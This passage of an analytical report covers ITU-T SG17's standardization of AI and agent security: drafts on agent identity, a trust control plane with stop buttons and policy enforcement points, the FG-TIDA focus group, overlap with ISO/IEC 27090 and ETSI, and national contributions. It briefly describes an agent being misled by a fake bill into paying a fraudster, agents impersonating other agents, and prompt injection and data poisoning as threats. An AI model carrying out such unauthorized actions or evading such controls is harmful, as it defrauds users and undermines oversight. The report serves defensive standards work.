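| X.S-AIAI | Security framework and requirements for invocation by AI agents | 16/17 | TAP |
| X.aaia-sec | Security framework and technical requirements for autonomous agents | 16/17 | TAP |
| X.sg-AIAof | Security guidelines for orchestration frameworks | 16/17 | TAP |
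| X.aiidm | Data model for the identities of agents | 10/17 | TAP |
| X.id-AA-dis | Managing agents' identities with decentralized identity systems | 10/17 | AAP |

Invocation probably means that an agent calls a tool or another service, as when the customer's agent contacts the bank. Orchestration software divides a job among several agents and combines their work. In a decentralized identity system, an agent can show signed credentials to a service, so the service doesn't need to look the agent up in a central directory.

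These drafts are at an early stage. China Mobile submitted the first revision of X.S-AIAI in August 2026, and China Telecom and ZTE did the same for X.aaia-sec that month. A single bill payment could fall under all five drafts, so their editors will need to agree on what an agent's identity is. X.aiidm seems the natural place to define it, since it proposes a "canonical" data model, but it belongs to a different Question from the three security drafts. It also has a difficult problem to solve, because an agent can keep its name and cryptographic keys while an update to the underlying model changes its behavior. The bank might then have good reason to trust the agent before the update but not after it.

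SG17 has also begun a Technical Report on threats to the open-source agent framework OpenClaw and another on an "AI accountability manifest". At the Chongqing workshop in September 2026, ITU put unauthorized actions and agents that impersonate other agents on the agenda of the opening session.

### The trust control plane

ITU proposes a trust control plane to address the problem of the fake bill. The term comes from networking, where the control plane decides which routes data takes and other equipment forwards the data. A trust control plane would decide what agents may do while they are working. *AI Standards for Global Impact* describes one that sets objectives for systems of several agents, for qualities such as security, privacy, safety and resilience. People could intervene with a "stop button" or a "let-go button", which would presumably let an agent continue by itself.

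The terms of reference list the main components. A policy decision point decides whether to allow an action, and a policy enforcement point carries out the decision. Other components pass information about trust between agents and keep that information consistent throughout the system.

With the fake bill, the agent might request a €480 payment to the fraudster. An enforcement point in the bank's payment system would hold the request and consult the decision point, which would confirm the agent's identity and permission but also find that the agent has paid the same six companies all year. Because this payee is new, it would ask the customer to confirm the payment, and the customer would press stop. The control plane would then warn the other services that the agent uses.

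Here too, the important check compares behavior with a baseline, so it has the same weakness as the bank's monitoring of its analyst. If the bank asks about every new payee, customers may start to confirm payments without reading them, but some frauds will get through if it asks rarely. ITU recognizes this general difficulty and wants human control that does not become too burdensome at scale.

Deciding who would run the control plane is a harder problem. ITU observes that no single authority can establish or enforce trust when agents work across organizations and borders. A shop in another country would have to accept the bank's warning, and it would also need protection against false warnings, which a competitor could use to get an honest agent blocked. Nobody has had to settle this yet, because the architecture is still only an example of work that members could propose.

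### The Focus Group on Trust and Identity

SG17 set up the Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI (FG-TIDA) in June 2026 to explore these questions before formal standardization. ITU (2026) announced the group on 9 July at the AI for Good summit in Geneva. Constantin (2026) wrote in *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* that many organizations can't say how many agents they run or what each may do.

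The group's scope covers trust and digital identity for people and agents, including agents that control robots. ITU sees no practical way to separate the two, because agents act for people and use services built for people. The planned outputs include common definitions, use cases, architectures, trust frameworks, machine-readable trust information and criteria for assessing agents. An annex lists more specific proposals, including a study of whether X.509, SG17's standard for certificates, can meet the needs of agents, and a project on payments by agents and how they fit with the plans of companies such as Mastercard and Visa.

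The terms of reference exclude AI governance, national digital IDs and the protocols that agents use. Leaving out protocols keeps the group out of a crowded field, but it will depend on the protocols' designers because agents will have to prove their identity and authority through those protocols. SG17 has begun to look for partners, and in ITU's *LS on the SG17 Agentic AI security and trust standardization programme* (2026) it invited the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for logging in to online services.

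The focus group's work may also overlap with SG17's own. The focus group is not supposed to take up subjects that a study group is already addressing, but SG17 opened X.aiidm and other drafts on agents' identities at the same meeting where the focus group was created. The chairs of the two groups will settle such overlaps case by case.

ITU lists two co-chairs for the focus group, Debora Comparin of the French company Thales and Amir Banifatemi of Cognizant in the United Kingdom. The vice-chairs are Liangliang Zhang of Huawei in China and Sounil Yu of Knostic in the United States. ITU scheduled the first meeting for 30 November and 1 December 2026 at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris, and the second for 26 and 27 January 2027 in Geneva. A week before the Paris meeting, it had not announced any working groups. Unlike SG17, the focus group is free and open to anyone from an ITU member country.

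The focus group approves its reports and specifications by consensus, but they are not ITU-T Recommendations. For them to become Recommendations, SG17 would have to take them up as work items and put them through TAP or AAP. If an architecture for the trust control plane went through TAP, the slower process, a single delegation could still block it, no matter how many outside experts in the focus group had agreed on it.

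## Overlap with ISO/IEC, who writes the texts, and the criticisms

### Shared texts, citations and letters

ISO and IEC, two standards organizations whose members are national bodies, also produce standards for securing AI systems. Within JTC 1, their joint committee for information technology, subcommittee SC 27 handles security and SC 42 handles AI. SG17 can write a text with such a subcommittee, cite its standards, or exchange letters with it.

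ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Guide for ITU-T and JTC 1 Cooperation* (2022) describes two ways to write a text jointly. Experts from both sides meet as a single team if the subject is difficult, or the two groups develop the draft in turn at their own meetings if it is simple. Each organization then approves the result by its own procedure. Two versions with identical wording are a "common text", while versions that agree technically but differ in wording are a "twin text". Either side can leave at any time, and both may keep using what they wrote together.

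SG17's best-known standard, X.509, is a common text also published as ISO/IEC 9594-8. Another common text is X.1631, on security controls for cloud services, which SG17 approved in a revised version on 11 December 2025. ITU-T's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025) lists ISO/IEC 27017 as the identical standard, so a bank can ask its cloud provider to follow either one and get the same controls. ITU-T and ISO/IEC are supposed to synchronize their approvals, but the new ISO/IEC edition came out only in August 2026, according to ISO27001security, a website run by the consultancy IsecT. The revised X.1631 therefore had no identical ISO/IEC edition for about eight months.

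X.1901 is a less clear case. It covers age assurance, which means checking that someone is old enough for a product or website. In December 2025, SG17 still planned to approve it as a common text with ISO/IEC 27566-1, which ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025) dates to that month. But ITU-T's *Age assurance systems* (2026), which records the version approved on 9 April 2026, labels it "Twinned". Either the wording diverged before approval or someone changed the label, so a company that has to follow both standards should compare their texts.

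Both of these Recommendations went through TAP. According to the cooperation guide, nearly all joint texts are expected to use the faster AAP, because they usually have no policy implications. Under TAP, one delegation can block a text that ISO and IEC members have already accepted.

None of the main AI drafts is a joint text. The field for an equivalent standard is blank in the work-program entry for X.2211, on securing AI systems, and in ITU's June 2026 list for X.2212, X.2213 and X.2214. X.2211 cites SC 27's work instead. It refers to ISO/IEC 27090, on security threats to AI systems, for high-level countermeasures, and takes its model of an AI system from ISO/IEC 27091, on privacy. ITU gives both numbers the prefix "b-", which marks bibliography entries, so a company could comply with X.2211 without complying with either of them.

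ISO/IEC (2026) published 27090 on 14 October 2026. ISO/IEC (2026) registered the privacy standard, 27091, as a final draft on 13 July, and no later stage is on record. SG17 determined X.2211 in June, so the X.2211 editors were working from drafts of both standards. Late changes to the system model in 27091 could still cause them trouble, but this is unlikely, since national bodies only vote yes or no on a final draft and the 27091 editors can then correct only obvious errors.

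XSTR-SEC-AI, the 2022 Technical Report, also uses terms defined outside SG17, apparently in ISO/IEC 22989, SC 42's standard for AI concepts and terminology. The report's editors still used some odd names for attacks. SC 42 has since drafted an amendment to 22989, which ISO/IEC (2025) circulated to its members, so SG17 will have to keep checking its definitions against a standard that another committee controls.

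Standards bodies send each other letters called liaison statements, which bind neither side. In April 2025, SG17 wrote to SC 27, SC 42 and the European standards body ETSI about its new draft on fine-tuning generative models, according to a document list by ITU-T (2025). SG17 also told SC 42 and NIST, the US standards institute, about a draft on detecting AI-generated content. Before the June 2026 meeting, an SC 27 working group sent SG17 a letter for action, *LS on work related to Age Assurance Systems* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27, 2026).

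A letter can prevent duplication only if the recipient reads it and changes a plan. SG17 received 55 letters, on all subjects, for its June 2026 meeting and sent about 27. It opened 71 new work items at that meeting, so most of them can't have had their own letter.

### ETSI and the rest of ITU

ETSI has a committee on securing AI, which SG17's liaison lists call ETSI SAI. ETSI's TS 104 223, a set of baseline security requirements for AI published in April 2025, grew out of a British government code of practice. SG17's chair, Arnaud Taddei, credits much of ETSI's progress to Britain. In TelecomTV's *What’s the point of the ITU in cybersecurity?*, an interview recorded in November 2025, he named Cognizant, Google, Alibaba and South Korea as influences on SG17. He thinks they have given SG17 a lead on AI agents and the trust control plane.

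The interviewer was Patrick Donegan, founder of the research firm HardenStance and a sceptic about ITU's role in security. He asked why telecommunications bodies should standardize AI security when companies outside the sector lead in AI. Taddei replied that network operators were early users of machine learning because they had large amounts of data and needed to automate their networks. That explains why operators want standards for their own systems, but it is a weaker reason for them to write requirements for chat assistants in general.

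Taddei admitted that ETSI and SG17 had started overlapping work and that there was "a lot of tension" between standards bodies. He blamed the rapid arrival of generative AI and then agents. The two groups now attend each other's meetings, and he suggested that they might write a common text where their work overlaps. SG17's strategy also leaves some subjects to other bodies.

SG17 also has problems with overlap inside ITU. Study Group 13 works on future networks and cloud computing, and Study Group 21 works on multimedia, but the division is less clear when a multimedia standard is about security. In April 2025, Study Group 21 was starting H.VADS, on assessing services that detect whether a video is authentic. SG17 replied to Study Group 21's letter about H.VADS in the same week that it opened its own draft on detecting AI-generated content. A year later, SG17 began X.sem-ddm, on testing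 deepfake detectors. Companies that sell these detectors may eventually have to consult all three documents.

Several ITU bodies try to keep track of these standards. A joint coordination activity on machine learning maintains a standards roadmap, to which SG17 contributes. A focus group on networks with AI built in asked SG17 for contributions in 2025. ITU also runs an AI Standards Exchange with a public database of standards from several organizations. These can help readers find overlapping texts, but removing the overlap is harder because a study group would have to give up work that its members proposed.

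### Who contributes

Most written proposals to SG17 come from China and South Korea. The counts below cover all the group's subjects, including quantum keys and connected cars. Fractional counts probably come from papers that members from several countries submitted together.

| Plenary | All contributions | China | South Korea | Share of these two | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 189 | 83 | 67 | 79% | 5.5 | 2.5 |
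| December 2025 | 221 | 84.5 | 75.5 | 72% | 9 | 4 |
| June 2026 | 221 | 72.6 | 78.3 | 68% | 18.5 | 1 |

The combined share of China and South Korea is falling, mainly because Britain now contributes more. ITU puts the share of the whole Asia-Pacific region at 83% in June 2026, but its own figures (172.9 of 221) give 78%. The 83% is correct for the previous meeting, so ITU may have forgotten to update it. Delegates came from 54 countries in June, but only 23 countries and territories appear in the list of contributions.

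No such table exists for AI alone, but the papers for the September 2026 meeting in Chongqing give some idea of who contributes. ITU-T (2026) lists 137 papers. Of the last 50, ten were for Question 16/17, the AI security team. Chinese organizations submitted six of these and India's telecommunications department submitted four. The British government contributed to ten of the 50, but none of those ten has AI in its title. Most were about general cybersecurity architecture, so Britain's growing activity may have little effect on the AI texts.

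The number of firms is small too. The six Chinese papers came from China Mobile, China Unicom, China Telecom, ZTE and CAICT. The three operators are state-owned and CAICT is a state institute, so the five organizations are less independent of each other than they appear. The supporters of X.2211 are all South Korean.

Taddei acknowledged the imbalance, telling TelecomTV that ITU is "mostly Asian based". He said China had asked him to promote SG17 in the West because it needed evidence that the group's standards were global. This is a fairly good reply to the suspicion that China wants to keep others out. American companies are free to join and submit papers, and a text by three Chinese operators may simply be the only one the group received.

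Some Western companies have joined. By December 2025, the French company Thales, the US companies Amazon and Zscaler, and Cognizant had become Sector Members, while Metomic, Logically AI and ServiceNow had become Associates. ITU also reports that people from the financial companies State Street, AXA and JP Morgan attended. According to Taddei, Google, already a member, had begun to propose work and had shared its AI security framework. Between the assembly of October 2024 and June 2026, ITU-T gained 13 members through SG17's efforts.

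But companies that join don't necessarily write texts. The number of US papers fell from four in December 2025 to one in June 2026, after several of these companies had joined. The number of papers is a rough measure of influence, because a complete draft and a small correction each count as one, and a delegation can also change a text by arguing in the meeting. Even so, whoever writes the first draft chooses its structure and examples, and decides which threats to leave out.

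Work shared with ISO/IEC can have a broader base of support. ITU-T's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* lists South Africa, Ghana, Liberia, Nigeria, Uganda, Sierra Leone, Qatar and South Korea's Soonchunhyang University as supporters of X.1901. For smaller countries, joining an existing project is probably easier than drafting an AI standard from scratch.

### States and engineers

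Governments have more power in SG17 than in most bodies that write internet standards, because any one of them can block a TAP text. One worry is that diplomats will judge the texts by national interest rather than technical merit. Donegan asked how states that attack one another's networks can write security standards together.

Taddei answered that the same states also have to defend their own networks and have a lot to lose. He conceded that they do "damage control" at ITU, making sure that no country gets too far ahead, but said he had seen no geopolitical problem in his study group. At his first plenary as chair, in April 2025, he said, the United States, Canada and Britain helped China establish its AI work items "simply because they were good".

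He said China helped Western delegations in return with texts on STIX and TAXII, two formats for sharing information about cyber threats. Some participants considered terms such as "threat actor" inappropriate for a UN body. Taddei saw this as a tough but useful exercise in consensus that made each side understand the other. Seven months after the interview, SG17 discontinued both texts. ITU gave no reason, so the wording may not have been the cause, but the example no longer supports his case very well. The decision had little effect on security companies, because they can use the original formats, which the industry consortium OASIS publishes.

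A newer dispute concerns X.icd-schemas. This draft would turn the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework, a common format for records of security events, into an ITU-T Recommendation. Such a format lets a bank combine logs from different companies' products without translating each one. On 25 August 2026, Russia submitted a paper titled "Critical issues in the new draft Recommendation ITU-T X.icd-schemas". The next day, Britain, Amazon and Cisco submitted a tenth revision of the draft.

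This could be geopolitics, given who is on each side, or ordinary technical criticism, since the revision's title mentions a "repair" of the draft's catalogue of events, which suggests that something was wrong with it. If the draft takes the TAP route, Russia alone will be able to block it, whatever its reasons. Neither this draft nor the two on threat information is about AI, so Taddei's story about China is still the only first-hand account of how the large powers treat each other's AI proposals in SG17.

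The older disputes sometimes cited as evidence against SG17 arose elsewhere in ITU. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies were shaping ITU standards for facial recognition. Around the same time, Huawei and its partners proposed "New IP", a redesign of the internet's basic protocol, which Western governments and engineers strongly opposed. These cases explain why Western observers are wary of Chinese proposals at ITU, but they are poor evidence about an SG17 draft on, say, federated learning, which readers can judge by its content once SG17 publishes it.

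### Duplication, speed and adoption

The charge of duplication is strongest for attacks on AI systems. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090* describes SC 27's new standard as covering at least a dozen threats, including data poisoning, membership inference, model theft and prompt injection. The standard has about a page on each, explaining how the attack works, what it can do, and how to detect and mitigate it. One annex maps attacks to the stages of an AI system's life, which is also how SG17 organizes X.2211. Another covers federated machine learning, the subject of X.2212.

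SG17 defends X.2211 as more detailed than 27090. This is plausible, because 27090's page per threat leaves many questions open, such as the bank's questions about thresholds and limits for its fraud filter. If X.2211 answers such questions, the two texts complement each other. If it mostly consists of instructions like "detect poisoned data", the bank will have paid for a second audit without learning anything new.

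Few people can check the texts, since X.2211 is still restricted to members and ISO sells its standards. ISO/IEC charged 67 Swiss francs even for the draft of 27091. ITU normally publishes its approved Recommendations for free, which is a practical reason to have an ITU text as well, especially for readers in poorer countries.

The overlap is smaller in the rest of SG17's program. ISO/IEC 27090 does not cover criminals' misuse of AI against other people or the use of AI for defense. ISO27001security criticizes both omissions and says the standard covers accidents, design flaws and insiders too little. SG17's work on deepfakes, fraud and AI-assisted monitoring therefore has no counterpart in that standard, though ETSI or another ITU group may be working on the same topics.

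Critics are right that SG17 writes standards more slowly than AI develops, but so does ISO/IEC. SC 27 began work on 27090 in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and took about four years. ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090* calls the ISO process a "sausage machine" and estimates that a standard takes three years or more. X.2211 is on a similar schedule. A Technical Report can take as little as six months, but it sets no requirements.

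ISO27001security defends slow standards on the grounds that a committee can improve a standard in later editions, and that the best standards become stable foundations for a market. X.509 fits this description, since SG17 is now working on its tenth edition and the certificate format has changed slowly enough for revision to keep up. The planned Technical Report on threats to the agent framework OpenClaw is a riskier choice, because developers can rewrite the software before the report is ready. A text on how to limit an agent's authority should last longer than one about a specific framework.

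Evidence of adoption is the weakest part of SG17's case. Donegan accepted that X.509 is important but pointed out that it is decades old. Taddei cited X.1060, which covers running a cyber defense center, as a recent success. Donegan, who had covered cybersecurity for more than ten years, replied that he had "not heard of anyone using it".

Taddei said that he relied too much on the Western world. He said Japan had adopted X.1060 widely and about 30% of African countries had started to, partly because Japan paid its own experts to promote it there. He argued that Western organizations move more slowly because they already have their own arrangements. His explanation is reasonable, but he helped to create X.1060, and he didn't say how he had arrived at the 30% or what counts as having started.

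There have been few AI standards to adopt. X.1753, on using machine learning to protect data, has been in force for less than a year, and X.2211 to X.2214 were still awaiting approval in late November 2026. A lack of users at this stage is therefore not evidence against them. After approval, evidence of adoption would be a regulator referring to X.2211, a bank requiring it in a purchase contract, or a supplier outside China and South Korea claiming to comply with it.
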